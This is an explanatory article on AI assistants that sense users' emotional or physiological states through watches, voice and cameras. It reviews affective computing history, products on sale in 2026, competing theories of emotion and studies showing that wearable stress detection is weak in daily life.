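# Should AI Assistants Sense Users' Physiological or Emotional States and Adapt to Them?

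## What does it mean for an assistant to sense how a user feels?

A sensing assistant is an AI assistant that infers a user's state from signals the user did not deliberately send, and adapts its behaviour to that state. The signals can come from a watch, microphone or camera, and the state can be an emotion, a mood, tiredness or stress. Research on such machines goes back to 1995, when Rosalind Picard of the MIT Media Laboratory named the field in *Affective Computing*. She defined it as "computing that relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". General-purpose chatbots, which people use for email, homework and medical questions, can now receive some of the same signals. People disagree about whether these chatbots should use the signals to judge how a person feels and act on that judgement.

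Suppose a user asks an assistant at 11:40 p.m. for help with an angry draft of an email to a colleague who has taken credit for the user's work. Along with the request, the assistant receives data from the user's watch showing a heart rate of 96 beats a minute, compared with the usual 68 at that hour. The assistant tidies the draft, then suggests waiting until morning to send it.

That exchange follows a loop of four steps. First, the watch measures heart rate by shining light into the skin and tracking how the reflection varies as blood pulses through the wrist. Next comes state inference, which turns a signal ("96 beats a minute, sitting still") into a claim about the person ("stressed"). The assistant then adapts. Here it adds advice, but it could instead soften its tone, shorten its answer or hold back a notification until the user has calmed down. Last, the system observes the result.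 The heart rate may fall over the next ten minutes, or the user may ignore the advice and press send, and either outcome can change what the assistant does the next time the watch shows 96.

Inferring how a user feels from physical signals is the least reliable step. A heart rate of 96 is as consistent with a late coffee or good news as with anger. Picard pointed out in 1995 that exercise also raises the heart rate, and researchers still disagree about whether bodies, faces and voices reveal particular emotions at all.

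The assistant in the example could offer the same advice without the watch, because the draft is plainly angry and the phone's clock gives the hour. The heart rate is useful only if it improves on that advice, for instance by helping the assistant distinguish a furious user from one who is calmly writing a stern email. A fair test of any sensing assistant therefore compares it with the same assistant without the sensor.

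It also matters whether the assistant tells the user why it is adapting. If it gives its reason ("your heart rate is well above normal"), the user can correct it. It could instead write more gently without explaining why. The wording may differ very little, but the user would have no way of knowing that data from their watch influenced the response.

### Affect, valence, arousal and self-report

Affect is feeling in the broad sense, which includes emotions such as anger, moods that last for hours, and states such as stress. Psychologists often describe it with two scales. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, and arousal is how activated or calm a person is, in body or mind. Anger and excitement are both high in arousal but opposite in valence. Other researchers prefer named categories, such as happy, angry or afraid, and many commercial systems output a score for each category.

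The two scales matter to engineers because sensors on the skin mostly pick up arousal, while an assistant usually needs to know valence. A user's heart may race from anxiety or from winning a prize, but a breathing exercise would suit only the anxious user. One of Picard's early examples depended on valence. A program that selects news would learn that too many stories, even well-chosen ones, annoy its reader, although on some days there can't be too many funny ones.

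Self-report is what people say they feel when someone asks, sometimes several times a day. Researchers usually check sensors against it, since no instrument measures feelings directly. But asking interrupts people, and they sometimes misremember or would rather not say. In *Toward computers that recognize and respond to user emotion*, Picard treated self-report as one of two main ways for a computer to learn about emotion. The other was concurrent expression, the signs of feeling that a person gives while busy with something else. An assistant senses how a user feels when it draws on something the user did not set out to tell it. Responding to a user who types "I'm furious" doesn't count as sensing, because the user has made a self-report.

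### What each signal measures, and how far users control it

Ranked roughly by how far a user can shape them, from most to least, the main sources are these:

| Source | What it records | Can the user shape it? | Can the user withhold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed words | What the user writes, and when | Almost entirely | Only by giving up the assistant |
| Face | Muscle movements, such as a smile or a frown | Largely, for short periods | Yes, by covering the camera |
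| Voice | Pitch, loudness, speed and pauses | Partly | Yes, by typing instead |
| Sleep | Its timing and length, which a watch estimates from movement and heart rate | Partly, through bedtime and habits | Yes, by taking the watch off at night |
| Heart rate and heart rate variability (HRV) | Beats per minute, and variation in the time between beats | A little, for example by breathing slowly | Yes, by taking the watch off or cutting the data link |
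| Pupils | Their size, from a camera close to the eye | Hardly | Yes, by covering the camera |
| Electrodermal activity (EDA) | Changes in the skin's electrical conductance as a person sweats | Hardly | Yes, by taking the sensor off |

Picard illustrated the difference between the top and the bottom of this ranking by noting that people admire a good poker face and asking whether anyone can perfect a "poker body". A nervous speaker may keep their voice steady but still have a clammy palm that anyone shaking their hand will notice. Bodily signals appeal to anyone who wants to know what a person is feeling because they are hard to hide, which is also a fair part of what makes them worrying.

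The signals that users control best are not always the easiest to withhold. Users can choose every word they type, but they can't use a chatbot without typing or speaking to it. They can withhold their pulse, which they can't choose, by taking off the watch that measures it. They have this option only while the sensor belongs to them and they know it is on, which is why a hidden or compulsory sensor is much more intrusive than a watch someone bought.

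Voice is hard to classify because speech carries tone as well as words. Hume AI, a company that sells software for analysing expression, notes that "I can't believe it" might convey excitement after good news, frustration after a setback or amusement in a playful exchange. The transcript is the same in each case, so software that works from the audio has more to go on. The supply of audio is also growing. *Your Apple Watch Can Listen In on Conversations* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that an Apple Watch or Amazon's Bee bracelet can now capture all of a wearer's conversations.

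HRV tends to fall under strain, while EDA tends to rise with arousal. Google, whose watches measure EDA, gives the example of hands sweating before a speech and tells users to expect fewer responses the calmer they are. Pupils widen with arousal and mental effort, but also in the dark, so the late-night email writer would have large pupils in any mood. Unlike these signals, sleep data describes the previous night. An assistant that knows the user slept for four hours might reasonably guess that they are short-tempered, but the data doesn't show how they feel now.

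### From the sentograph to the language model

Others had tried to measure feeling before Picard did. Picard (2010) recalled reading a newspaper article about the inventor Manfred Clynes. Clynes had built a "sentograph", which recorded slight changes in finger pressure on a button that did not move. The pushes showed characteristic patterns for joy, sadness, anger and several other feelings.

The sentograph needed a person willing to sit and press it. In her 1995 paper, Picard moved the sensing into the ordinary use of a computer. She imagined a computer piano teacher that reads the pupil's face, and perhaps other bodily changes, along with timing and phrasing. If the pupil is playing well and seems interested, the program sets harder exercises. If the pupil is frustrated and making many mistakes, it slows down and offers encouragement. Distress without mistakes is harder to interpret. Picard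 thought it might mean that the music was a moving requiem, that a piano key had stuck, or that the program needed to ask for more information. The example already contains the full loop of sensing and adapting, as well as an ambiguity about the cause of distress that a sensor alone can't resolve.

A book of the same title followed in 1997. *Affective Computing for HCI* (1999) opens by conceding that some machines are useful as rigid tools and may as well stay that way. Picard thought the case for adapting was strongest where a user's frustration, confusion or interest indicated when and how the machine should change. Picard's students were also building the hardware. In *Wearable and Automotive Systems for Affect Recognition from Physiology*, Healey (2000) designed wearable and in-car systems that recognised affective patterns in physiological signals.

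Systems of that generation typically recognized a short list of states. Engineers trained a classifier, a program that sorts readings into those states, and wrote a response for each one. A large language model, which generates text by continuing the text it receives, can work without a classifier or prewritten responses. Software writes the readings out in words and numbers ("heart rate 96, usual 68, no movement for 20 minutes, slept 5 h 10 min") and places them in the model's input next to the user's message, and the model replies to both. A developer may instruct the model, for example, to suggest a pause when the user seems stressed. The model can also relate the readings to how the user may feel without being told to, because its training text contains a great deal about fast heart rates and lack of sleep.

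Google's fitness coach summarises sensor data before it reaches the conversation. Google Research's *How we are building the personal health coach* describes a design with three software agents. One handles the conversation, another fetches, analyses and summarises data such as sleep and workouts, writing code where necessary, and a third supplies expertise in a field such as fitness.

State inference is harder to find in a language model than in a classifier. A classifier outputs a label such as "stressed", which an engineer can look up and count, while a language model's inference may show only in a gentler sentence. A company can truthfully say its assistant has no emotion feature even though the model sometimes infers stress from a bad week of sleep data and a curt message. Makers' claims about emotion are therefore better evidence of what they intend than of what their models do.

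### What is on sale in late 2026

Chatbots that connect to health apps work mainly from stored records. In July 2026, OpenAI opened the current version of ChatGPT's Health feature to US users. It takes in data from Apple Health or Android's Health Connect, the phone software that watches and fitness apps use to share their readings. OpenAI's help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, describes synced data, charts of trends, and unprompted updates when a new trend appears. Owners of an Oura ring or a WHOOP band can also sync their readings this way, though some of the makers' own figures, such as a sleep score, may not transfer. The uses OpenAI suggests include explaining lab results and understanding sleep and activity trends, but not inferring emotion.

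The feature extends beyond medical questions. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), early testers held more than 70% of their health-related conversations outside the separate health area, so the company now lets ChatGPT use connected data in any conversation where it is relevant and the user's settings allow it. OpenAI gives the example of finding a restaurant that suits an allergy. In principle, ChatGPT could also use the week's sleep record when a user asks for help with an angry email.

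ChatGPT can also start a conversation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe "dots", agents that keep working between conversations. In October, dots began texting some US subscribers unprompted. OpenAI is now rolling out Health to dots as well. An agent that has access to a person's sleep data and can choose when to message them has two of the parts that a sensing assistant needs.

Anthropic began a similar rollout for its chatbot Claude in January 2026, in beta, for US subscribers on its Pro and Max plans. MacRumors' *Claude AI iPhone App Can Now Connect to Apple Health* (2026) reported that the shared data includes movement, sleep and activity patterns. Claude can look for patterns across these types of data. Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether Claude receives individual readings or summaries, and it made no claim there about emotion.

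Google sells the Google Health Coach, which runs on its Gemini models and is tied to its own watches and bands. The coach left its preview stage in May 2026 at $9.99 a month. Google says it can combine data including fitness and sleep metrics, nutrition, menstrual cycle tracking, local weather and medical records. According to Google, the coach sends a morning message about sleep and physical readiness, a breakdown after each workout, and an evening recap of how the body responded to the day. It may also suggest mindfulness exercises or ways to reduce stress, but Google does not present it as a way to detect emotions.

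Google does its live stress sensing on the Pixel Watch 4, which measures EDA continuously and combines it with heart rate, HRV and skin temperature to flag possible signs of stress. The watch uses the first month of wear to establish what is normal for that person. Google says the algorithm responds to "positive and negative stress, including excitement", so it detects arousal but not whether the feeling is pleasant or unpleasant. Google's *How Fitbit can help you measure stress* suggests that a person who sees a spike might try a mindfulness exercise, or might decide that they are simply full of energy and go for a run. This leaves the wearer to interpret the measurement, which is the riskiest step of the loop.

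Speech conveys tone in real time, but some voice systems discard most of that signal. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice* lists Standard voice mode alongside two newer options. Standard mode transcribes speech before generating a reply, so the language model doesn't receive the user's tone. The newer Live mode runs on GPT-Live, a model that takes in sound continuously while it speaks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) acknowledges that the company's original chain of separate models could lose information between models. It promotes GPT-Live for smoother turn-taking and better listening but doesn't claim that the model infers emotion, although a model that processes audio directly may be able to respond to tone.

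Google Cloud's developer guide, *Configure Gemini capabilities*, describes an "affective dialog" setting that makes the model try to understand and respond to the user's tone of voice and emotional expression. The setting applies to an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The newer Gemini 3.8 Live does not require it, and the guide leaves unclear whether that model has the same behaviour built in.

Hume's Empathic Voice Interface, the most explicit product of all, measured the tune, rhythm and timbre of a user's speech and used them to guide both the wording and the sound of its reply. It responded to frustration with an apologetic tone and to sadness with sympathy. Hume ended access on 13 November 2026, according to Hume AI's *Speech-to-Speech (EVI)*. The company now offers measurement without the adapted replies. Hume AI's *Expression Measurement API* lets developers score live or recorded speech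 against as many as 413 named expressions, and faces against 48. Suggested uses include labelling datasets and monitoring phone calls in progress, but developers decide what their products do with the scores.

The products that connect a language model to the body mostly work from records and summaries, and their makers claim little about feelings, while the products that respond to emotion do it through the voice. The Pixel Watch 4 falls between these groups because it uses a live bodily signal, but Google is cautious in what it claims. None of these makers describes the full late-night email exchange, in which a pulse reading arrives mid-conversation and changes the reply. But most of the parts are on the market, and combining them looks more like a product decision than a research problem.

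### Prototypes and patents

Research prototypes have gone further than commercial products. Picard's group at MIT built a program that responded to users' frustration and seemed to ease it, and later researchers have built prototypes that offer stress support when a sensor reading suggests the user needs it. These systems show that a loop of sensing and adapting can work, though usually with few volunteers and with the researchers close by.

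A patent shows less than that, since a company can obtain one without building anything. Google has one for working out what triggers a person's stress. PhoneArena's *Google’s next big AI trick is figuring out what triggers your stress* describes a system that would do all the detection on the device, without needing to send biometric data or browsing history to the cloud. A watch can register that someone's pulse jumped at 11:40 p.m., and the browsing history from that minute would let software guess why.

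## Do bodies, faces and voices reveal what people feel?

Psychologists have argued for more than a century over whether each emotion has its own bodily pattern. If anger has one, a good enough sensor could in principle recognise anger in anyone. Otherwise, even with better sensors, an assistant would have to know a good deal about the person and the situation before it could connect a racing pulse with anger.

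### Three accounts of emotion

According to the basic-emotion view, which the American psychologist Paul Ekman made famous, all people share a small set of emotions, each with a typical expression. The usual list is anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Ekman's best-known evidence comes from Papua New Guinea, where he asked members of a preliterate group to show how they would look if, for example, their child had died. A 2026 review, *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, reports that Americans recognised these expressions with high accuracy, and that the New Guineans reliably recognised posed American faces.

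Ekman's collaborator Robert Levenson looked for similar patterns in the autonomic nervous system, which runs the heart, lungs and sweat glands without conscious effort. In a 1983 experiment with 16 people, Ekman, Levenson and Wallace Friesen found that heart rate rose most in anger and hardly changed in disgust. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) calls the idea that each emotion has its own bodily pattern the fingerprint hypothesis. Its defenders accept that people mask their feelings and that no two episodes of anger are identical, but they expect episodes of the same emotion to share a recognisable pattern. On this view, a sensor with enough signals could identify a strong emotion, even in a stranger.

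Lisa Feldman Barrett of Northeastern University rejects the idea that all cases of an emotion share a core. On her constructionist view, "anger" names a varied population of episodes. The heart and sweat glands support whatever a person is doing or about to do, and angry people do many different things. The late-night email writer might sit rigid, pace the kitchen or laugh in disbelief, each of which makes different demands on the body. The episode becomes anger when the brain interprets the body's state in light of the situation and past experience. If Barrett is right, a sensor could detect the body preparing for action, but it would find no pattern that appears in every case of anger and in no other emotion.

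Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner agree with Ekman that expressions carry information about emotion, but they find many more than six kinds, which blend into one another. A single laugh might mix amusement with embarrassment. In 2019 Keltner, Cowen and two colleagues put the number of distinct expressions at "upwards of 20", counting those that combine the face with other signals. Cowen later founded Hume AI, whose long lists of named expressions reflect this approach. The approach implies that a sensor could detect a profile of several expressions at different strengths, but that profile would not directly show what a person feels. Keltner and Daniel Cordaro wrote in 2017 that there is "no one-to-one correspondence" between particular facial or vocal cues and every experience of an emotion.

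### Faces

The most thorough test of the facial evidence is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019). Barrett is a party to the dispute, but some of her co-authors had earlier published studies that took the standard expressions for granted. The paper mainly examines whether the link between a facial expression and an emotion is reliable and specific. A scowl is a reliable sign of anger if angry people usually scowl, and a specific one if people seldom scowl for other reasons, such as concentration or indigestion.

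The largest analysis that Barrett and colleagues report pooled 76 studies with 4,487 participants. Experimenters exposed people to something emotional, then compared their facial movements with the expression that the standard view predicts. The predicted expression appeared in 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% across emotions. The average correlation between the strength of the expression and the measure of emotion was 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Barrett and colleagues count rates of 20% to 39% as weak support and require at least 70% for strong support.

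These figures describe how often an emotion produces the expected face. An assistant with a camera has to infer the emotion from the face, so it also needs to know how often people make that face when they feel something else. Most of the studies didn't report this, and the available examples are not encouraging. People can deliberately produce the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, even though many psychologists regard it as the mark of real happiness. Only 8 of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match made one, and all eight were interacting with someone at the time. Facing an audience predicted the smile better than the winners' reported happiness did.

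Even professional actors vary in the facial expressions they use to portray an emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that covered 13 categories of emotion. The actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate reliability and specificity.

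Barrett and colleagues also question the evidence that people everywhere recognise the same expressions. Many experiments ask participants to match a face to a word from a short list, which prevents them from answering "confused" or "in pain" and inflates agreement. When researchers let the Hadza, a people of Tanzania, use their own words, 65% called a scowling face angry, but they often called frowning and gasping faces angry too. Trobriand Islanders, in Papua New Guinea, read the wide-eyed gasp that supposedly shows fear as a threat. According to Richard Sorenson, who took part in Ekman's early work in the region, when someone described a face as "just looking", the researchers asked for an emotion word instead.

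People smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than they would by chance, so a scowl is some evidence of anger. But that evidence is too weak for an assistant to act on unless something else also suggests the user is angry.

### Hearts, lungs and sweat glands

Siegel and colleagues, with Barrett as a senior author, did the equivalent work for the body. They combined 202 laboratory studies in which researchers induced an emotion, for instance with a film or an insult, and compared each bodily measure with its level beforehand. They expressed each change as an effect size, *d*, roughly the average change divided by the spread of the measurements. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

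| State induced | Change in heart rate (*d*) | Change in skin conductance responses (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Fear | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Sadness | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Happiness | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Disgust | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Neutral | 0.21 | 0.15 |

Average bodily responses differ between emotions. The heart-rate column shows the same gap between anger and disgust that Ekman and Levenson saw in 16 people. Breathing differed more between emotions. It sped up far more in anger (1.47) than in happiness (0.47), although the anger figure is based on only 109 people. But no measure distinguished one emotion from all the others. Fear also speeds up breathing, and results for the same emotion varied widely from study to study. Differences in method, such as the use of films or the quality of the recording, explained no more than about 5% of that variation.

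A combination of measures might still reveal an emotion. To check, Siegel and colleagues trained a program to sort 241 sets of results into the five emotions and neutral. It got 76 right, or 31.5%. Labelling every set "anger" would have got 75 right, because 75 of the sets came from anger experiments. The test was rough, though, because the program used study averages rather than data from individuals, and the researchers had to estimate more than half of the measurements, which were missing.

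The main review on the other side, published by Sylvia Kreibig in 2010, summarised the typical bodily responses to 16 emotions across 134 studies and concluded that the responses are considerably specific to each emotion. Many researchers accept this. *How to improve eyewitness testimony research* calls Kreibig's evidence convincing, but warns that one measure alone can't show which emotion a person feels. Siegel and colleagues object that Kreibig recorded the most common direction of change without giving larger studies more weight. That method can show that hearts usually speed up in fear, but not by how much or how consistently. I would therefore rely more on the later figures, though I'm not convinced they settle the question.

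Levenson argues that a film clip in a laboratory may be too weak to produce the full bodily pattern, which would appear only in real life. This objection applies to both reviews, and the statistics can't rule it out, because Siegel and colleagues excluded studies done outside the laboratory. Newer work also gives the fingerprint hypothesis some support. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* (2022) searched for recurring bodily states in people watching five emotional clips, without using information about which clip was playing. Some states still clustered in particular clips. But everyone saw the clips in the same order, so tiredness or the order itself could have contributed. The participants were also all healthy older adults.

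Failures to replicate are harder to explain for those who defend the view that bodies reveal emotions. Two research teams used the same music and films, and each trained a program that could use bodily signals to distinguish emotions. The patterns that worked in one experiment did not match those in the other. A company that tests its detector in only one laboratory could easily find after launch that its patterns don't hold elsewhere.

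### Why arousal is easier to measure than valence

The table's skin-conductance column shows that all five emotions made people sweat more, by similar amounts, while neutral material had little effect. Measuring sweat can help distinguish an emotional person from a calm one, but it barely helps determine whether the emotion is pleasant.

This is because the autonomic nervous system supplies the body with what it needs for action. Someone running to meet a friend at an airport and someone running from a dog both need more blood and oxygen, and how they feel about running makes little difference to how much they need. This physical response is a large part of arousal, whereas valence depends on what the situation means to the person.

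Excitement and fear are an obvious pair to confuse, but Siegel and colleagues couldn't compare them directly because they found only two results for excitement, too few to analyse. The nearest comparison is between happiness and fear, whose plausible ranges for the average rise in heart rate overlap heavily (0.13 to 0.52 for happiness, 0.23 to 0.76 for fear). Excitement usually activates the body more than the happiness produced by a pleasant film, so it probably looks even more like fear.

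Across the studies that Siegel and colleagues pooled, heart rate rose almost equally in happiness and sadness, which suggests that it is a poor guide to valence, or how pleasant a feeling is. Some researchers do treat it as a sign of valence, and it may well respond to valence in a controlled task. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* (2020) lists heart rate and facial muscle activity as specific to valence, and lists skin conductance and pupil size under arousal. A faster pulse can also have more than one cause. One branch of the autonomic nervous system speeds the heart up and the other slows it down, and *A Multi-Component Model of Emotion Response Convergence* (2025) reviews evidence that each can act independently. The pulse may therefore rise because the first branch becomes more active or because the second becomes less active.

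Activity in the muscles used to smile and frown follows valence more closely. Electrodes on the face record it most sensitively, but people are unlikely to wear them for everyday tasks such as writing email. A camera records only visible movements, so it can't reliably distinguish smiles of pleasure from social smiles like those of the judo fighters.

Tone of voice may convey valence better, although neither of the large reviews was designed to examine it. Barrett and colleagues describe experiments in which the pleasant or unpleasant tone of a caregiver's voice influenced what 14-month-old infants chose to touch more than the caregiver's face or words did. But a caregiver warning a child wants the tone to be understood, unlike a tired user dictating a shopping list. In another experiment, seven-month-olds could tell sad faces from angry ones only when they also heard voices, and they may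 just have noticed that the angry voices sounded more activated.

### What counts as a correct reading?

All of these studies need some way to establish what a person really felt. Engineers call this the ground truth, the answer they score a system against. Three kinds are common for emotion, and a claim such as "85% accurate" means something different under each.

| Answer used for scoring | What "85% accurate" would mean | What can go wrong |
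|---|---|---|
| The person's own report | The system agreed with what people said they felt | People may misjudge a feeling, hide it or lack a word for it |
| Observers' judgement | The system agreed with people who watched or listened | Observers may share a mistaken belief, such as that a scowl means anger |
| The experimenter's intention | The system identified the emotion that the film or task was meant to cause | The film may have bored the person it was meant to frighten |

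Barrett and colleagues argue that no objective measure can establish what a person feels, because nobody has found a bodily or brain pattern that reliably identifies an emotion. Researchers looking for such a pattern must first decide when the emotion is present, which they do by asking someone or by assuming it. The accuracy they report is therefore how closely a machine's output matches a human judgement.

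The choice of labels affects what a system learns. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization* (2020) points out that researchers typically start with a list of emotions, select clips they expect to show each one clearly, and train a program to tell them apart. The program can succeed even if the list poorly describes how people feel outside the laboratory. In the study of actors, people's judgements of a face depended on whether they also read the scenario behind it. A program trained on observers' labels for cropped faces would therefore copy judgements that the same observers might revise if they knew the context.

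The problem also weakens the case against fingerprints. Siegel and colleagues usually accepted each experimenter's name for the emotion, even when one team called a task "fear" and another called a similar task "anger". If some labels were wrong, real differences between the emotions would look smaller than they are. Unreliable self-reports would likewise lower the correlation between faces and feelings. A defender of Ekman can fairly claim that the true links are stronger than the published ones. This does little to help a company building an assistant, since it has no better labels to train on.

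### What each theory allows an assistant to infer

A modest claim about the body is consistent with all three accounts. The assistant in the email example could tell the user that they seem more activated than they usually are at that hour. This compares the user with their own past and does not specify a cause.

The basic-emotion view would let a system make a stronger claim, such as telling someone it has never met "you are angry". But even its defenders would want the emotion to be strong, several signals to appear at once and the user not to be masking the feeling, and a watch can rarely confirm these conditions. Cowen and Keltner's account supports describing an expression by degrees, such as saying that a voice sounds mostly frustrated and partly amused. Inferring how the speaker feels is a further step, because people can sound frustrated for effect.

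Barrett's account rules out a universal anger detector, but it leaves room for an assistant that learns one user's patterns. Barrett and colleagues think the way anger shows itself may vary with such things as where people are, who is with them, how they slept and what happened a moment ago. A phone often holds this information. Suppose the email writer agrees to answer a short question about their mood on some evenings. After a few months, the assistant might find that a pulse above 90 usually goes with anger when this user is writing to colleagues late at night, but with laughter when they are messaging a sister.

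The large reviews can't show whether learning an individual user's patterns would work. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* (2020) explains that a meta-analysis combines data across people and situations, so it can't properly test how one person varies from one occasion to the next. A pattern could be dependable in one user and disappear when averaged across thousands. The constructionist view is another reason for caution, because it holds that the same person's body can respond differently to the same situation on different days. A personal model would still give only probabilities, it would be only as good as the user's own answers, and it would have to learn from scratch with each new user.

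## How accurate are the readings in daily life?

Consumer watches' readings match wearers' own reports of sleep moderately well and of stress hardly at all. For *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025) gave students in the Netherlands a Garmin Vivosmart 4 to wear for 85 days. Four times a day, a phone app asked them to rate "I feel stressed right now" and "I feel tired right now" from 1 to 7. The morning survey also asked whether they had slept well. The main results cover 730 students for stress, 781 for tiredness and 709 for sleep.

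The watch calculates a stress score from 0 to 100 every three minutes, using heart rate, HRV and movement. Siepe and colleagues averaged the score over the half hour around each survey and checked whether it was higher when a student felt more stressed than usual.

| What students reported | What the watch measured | Standardised association | Change in the watch's figure for each extra point reported |
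|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling stressed | Stress score, 0 to 100 | 0.026 | 0.5 points higher |
| Feeling tired | "Body battery", an estimate of energy from 0 to 100 | −0.082 | 1.6 points lower |
| Having slept well | Time asleep | 0.26 | About 20 minutes longer |

A standardised association of 0 means that the two measures are unrelated, and 1 or −1 means that they have a perfect positive or negative relationship. The figure for tiredness should be negative, because a tired person should have a low battery reading. Sleep had the strongest association even though the comparison was loose, since people can sleep for a long time and still sleep badly.

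The association between the score and reported stress is weak. Going from "not at all" stressed to "very much" would raise the score by only about 3 points out of 100, whereas evening scores were about 23 points higher than morning ones regardless of how the students felt. Without the time of day, the students' answers explained about 0.1% of the variation in the score. The association also differed between students. If it follows a bell curve across students, as the statistical model assumes, the score fell as stress rose for about a third of them, though usually by very little. Siepe and colleagues tried 15 ways of matching scores to surveys, with windows from 15 minutes to four hours, and the association was weak in all of them.

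Part of the explanation is that the score responds to arousal, which excitement also raises. It also picks up strain that people don't feel. Siepe and colleagues cite a study in which the same model of watch showed raised stress after a vaccination, even in people who reported no side effects. Garmin's calculation may add to the problem. About 57% of all scores fell between 0 and 25, the band Garmin labels as rest, with a sharp break at 25. Siepe and colleagues speculate that this keeps the watch from reporting stress too often, but they can't check because the algorithm is proprietary.

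The self-reports also had weaknesses. A single question had to cover everything people mean by stress, and the average answer was only 2.4 out of 7, so the data contain few episodes of severe stress. The study was exploratory, used one device and excluded students with moderate or severe depression. An assistant would learn almost nothing from this score about whether someone was having a stressful afternoon, though a watch might still detect a panic attack, or a different watch might do better.

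Some evidence suggests that the raw signal is more useful than the score. Rosenbach, Itzkovitch and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements*, tested the same Garmin model on 60 people who alternated between rest and mentally stressful tasks. The stress score differed between the two conditions, but it barely predicted how stressed people said they felt. Heart rate had the strongest link with their answers. This was a laboratory session in which nobody was climbing stairs or drinking coffee, so heart rate would probably lose some of its advantage in daily life.

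Sensors also miss a lot of data. The typical student in the Dutch study was missing 42% of the watch's stress readings, compared with 33% of the survey answers. The watch figure was partly due to the researchers discarding readings that the watch marked as exercise or too sparse to score. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a study that tried to predict which social media sessions people would regret, had no watch data for 24% of sessions. People forgot to put the watch back on after charging it or took it off to shower, and more readings were lost when the watch was loose on the skin. The survey questions in the Dutch study produced a more complete record than the watch, although developers often promote sensing as a way to avoid pestering users with questions.

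### Why laboratory scores are higher

Published accuracy figures can be much higher. *From Stress to Affect* (Hagos, Aryal and Burge, 2026) reports that its best model distinguished rest, stress and amusement with 99.02% accuracy in people it had not trained on. The data came from WESAD, a widely used set of recordings from 15 people who wore sensors on the chest and wrist. They gave a speech to a panel and did mental arithmetic for the stress condition, and read quietly for the rest condition. Chest sensors record breathing and movement, both of which change when someone talks, so a model could score well partly by recognising that a person is giving a speech, a clue it would not have if someone were silently typing an angry email.

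Psychological stress without physical effort appears to be much harder to detect. *Differentiating Physical and Psychological Stress Using Wearable Physiological Signals and Salivary Cortisol* (2026), a small proof-of-concept study, found that models using wearable data correctly identified more than 83% of physical stress and recovery but only about 50% of psychological states. The models misclassified half of the psychological stress episodes as rest.

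Many of the bodily measures these models use may also be irrelevant. *Reproducible Physiological Features in Affective Computing* (Gargano, Machkour and colleagues, 2025) examined 164 features of heartbeat and sweating in 30 people who used a joystick to report their arousal during short videos. Only two features, both from sweating, passed a strict test meant to screen out chance findings, and together they explained about a fifth of the variation in reported arousal. Most chatbots that connect to health apps receive plenty of heart data, but few watches measure sweat.

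Accuracy varies widely in studies of daily life, and the best results tend to come from the smallest samples. Sharma, Janakiraman and Chen (2026) reviewed 34 such studies in *Machine Learning Frameworks for Wearable-Based Stress Modeling in Naturalistic Settings*. Two reported perfect accuracy, but one followed ten people for a single day and the other had daily-life recordings from only three people. The largest study, with data from 1,002 office staff, sorted stress into three levels and was right 42% of the time, compared with about a third for random guessing.

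Sharma and colleagues also found possible data leakage in 19 of the 34 studies. Leakage means a model was trained on information it would not have in real use. In this field, the usual cause is that recordings of the same person end up in both the training and test data. The model can then learn to recognise the person, or even the particular recording.

Chai, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how much a detector's score depends on whether it is tested on new people, in *Artifact Annotations Partially Substitute for Per-User Calibration*. They scored a stress and amusement detector by F1, which combines the share of a system's alerts that are correct with the share of real episodes it catches. A perfect F1 is 1. The detector scored 0.997 when they split the WESAD recordings at random into short windows, but only 0.58 when they tested it on people whose data it had not been trained on. A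 buyer who saw only the higher figure could not judge how well the product would work for a new customer.

### Moving a model to new devices and new situations

A model may work on new people in the same experiment and still fail elsewhere. Amin, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Stress Detection Reproducibility to Consumer Wearable Sensors*, fitted 35 students with several devices and recorded them resting, counting backwards in sevens, hearing sudden loud noises and holding a hand in ice water. For each student, they tested models trained on the other students and a tool the team had trained earlier on different data.

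Amin and colleagues report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen stressful moment a higher stress rating than a randomly chosen restful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For mental arithmetic compared with rest, the median student's results were:

| Device | Signals | Trained on the other students | Trained on earlier studies |
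|---|---|---|---|
| Garmin Forerunner 55s, a consumer watch | Heart | 0.961 | 0.968 |
| Empatica E4, a research wristband | Heart | 0.905 | 0.913 |
| Empatica E4 | Heart and sweat | 0.953 | 0.723 |
| Biopac MP160, laboratory equipment | Heart and sweat | 1.0 | 0.999 |

The large fall, from 0.953 to 0.723, occurred when the model used the research wristband's sweat sensor. For at least a quarter of the students, the older tool's AUROC was about 0.4 or lower, which is worse than guessing. Amin and colleagues suspect that the quality of the wristband's data varies between studies, because the same tool did very well with sweat data from the laboratory equipment.

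The consumer watch, by contrast, performed no worse after the transfer. That is encouraging for sensing assistants, but the result covers only one kind of stress in a quiet room. When Amin and colleagues added the loud noises and the ice water, the Garmin's AUROC was about 0.73 with the new models and 0.75 with the older tool. They did not test whether the models could distinguish stress from excitement or a brisk walk.

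Changing the situation can reduce accuracy even when the device stays the same. Calza-Metre and Borzì (2026), in *Machine learning-based automatic stress detection*, used four datasets, all recorded with the Empatica E4. Two were laboratory experiments, one followed drivers around Tunis, and one recorded students speaking in public. Models trained and tested within a single dataset had F1 scores from 0.69 to 0.96. When deep learning models were tested on a dataset they had not trained on, their F1 fell by 21% on average. Further training on some of the new data recovered part of the loss.

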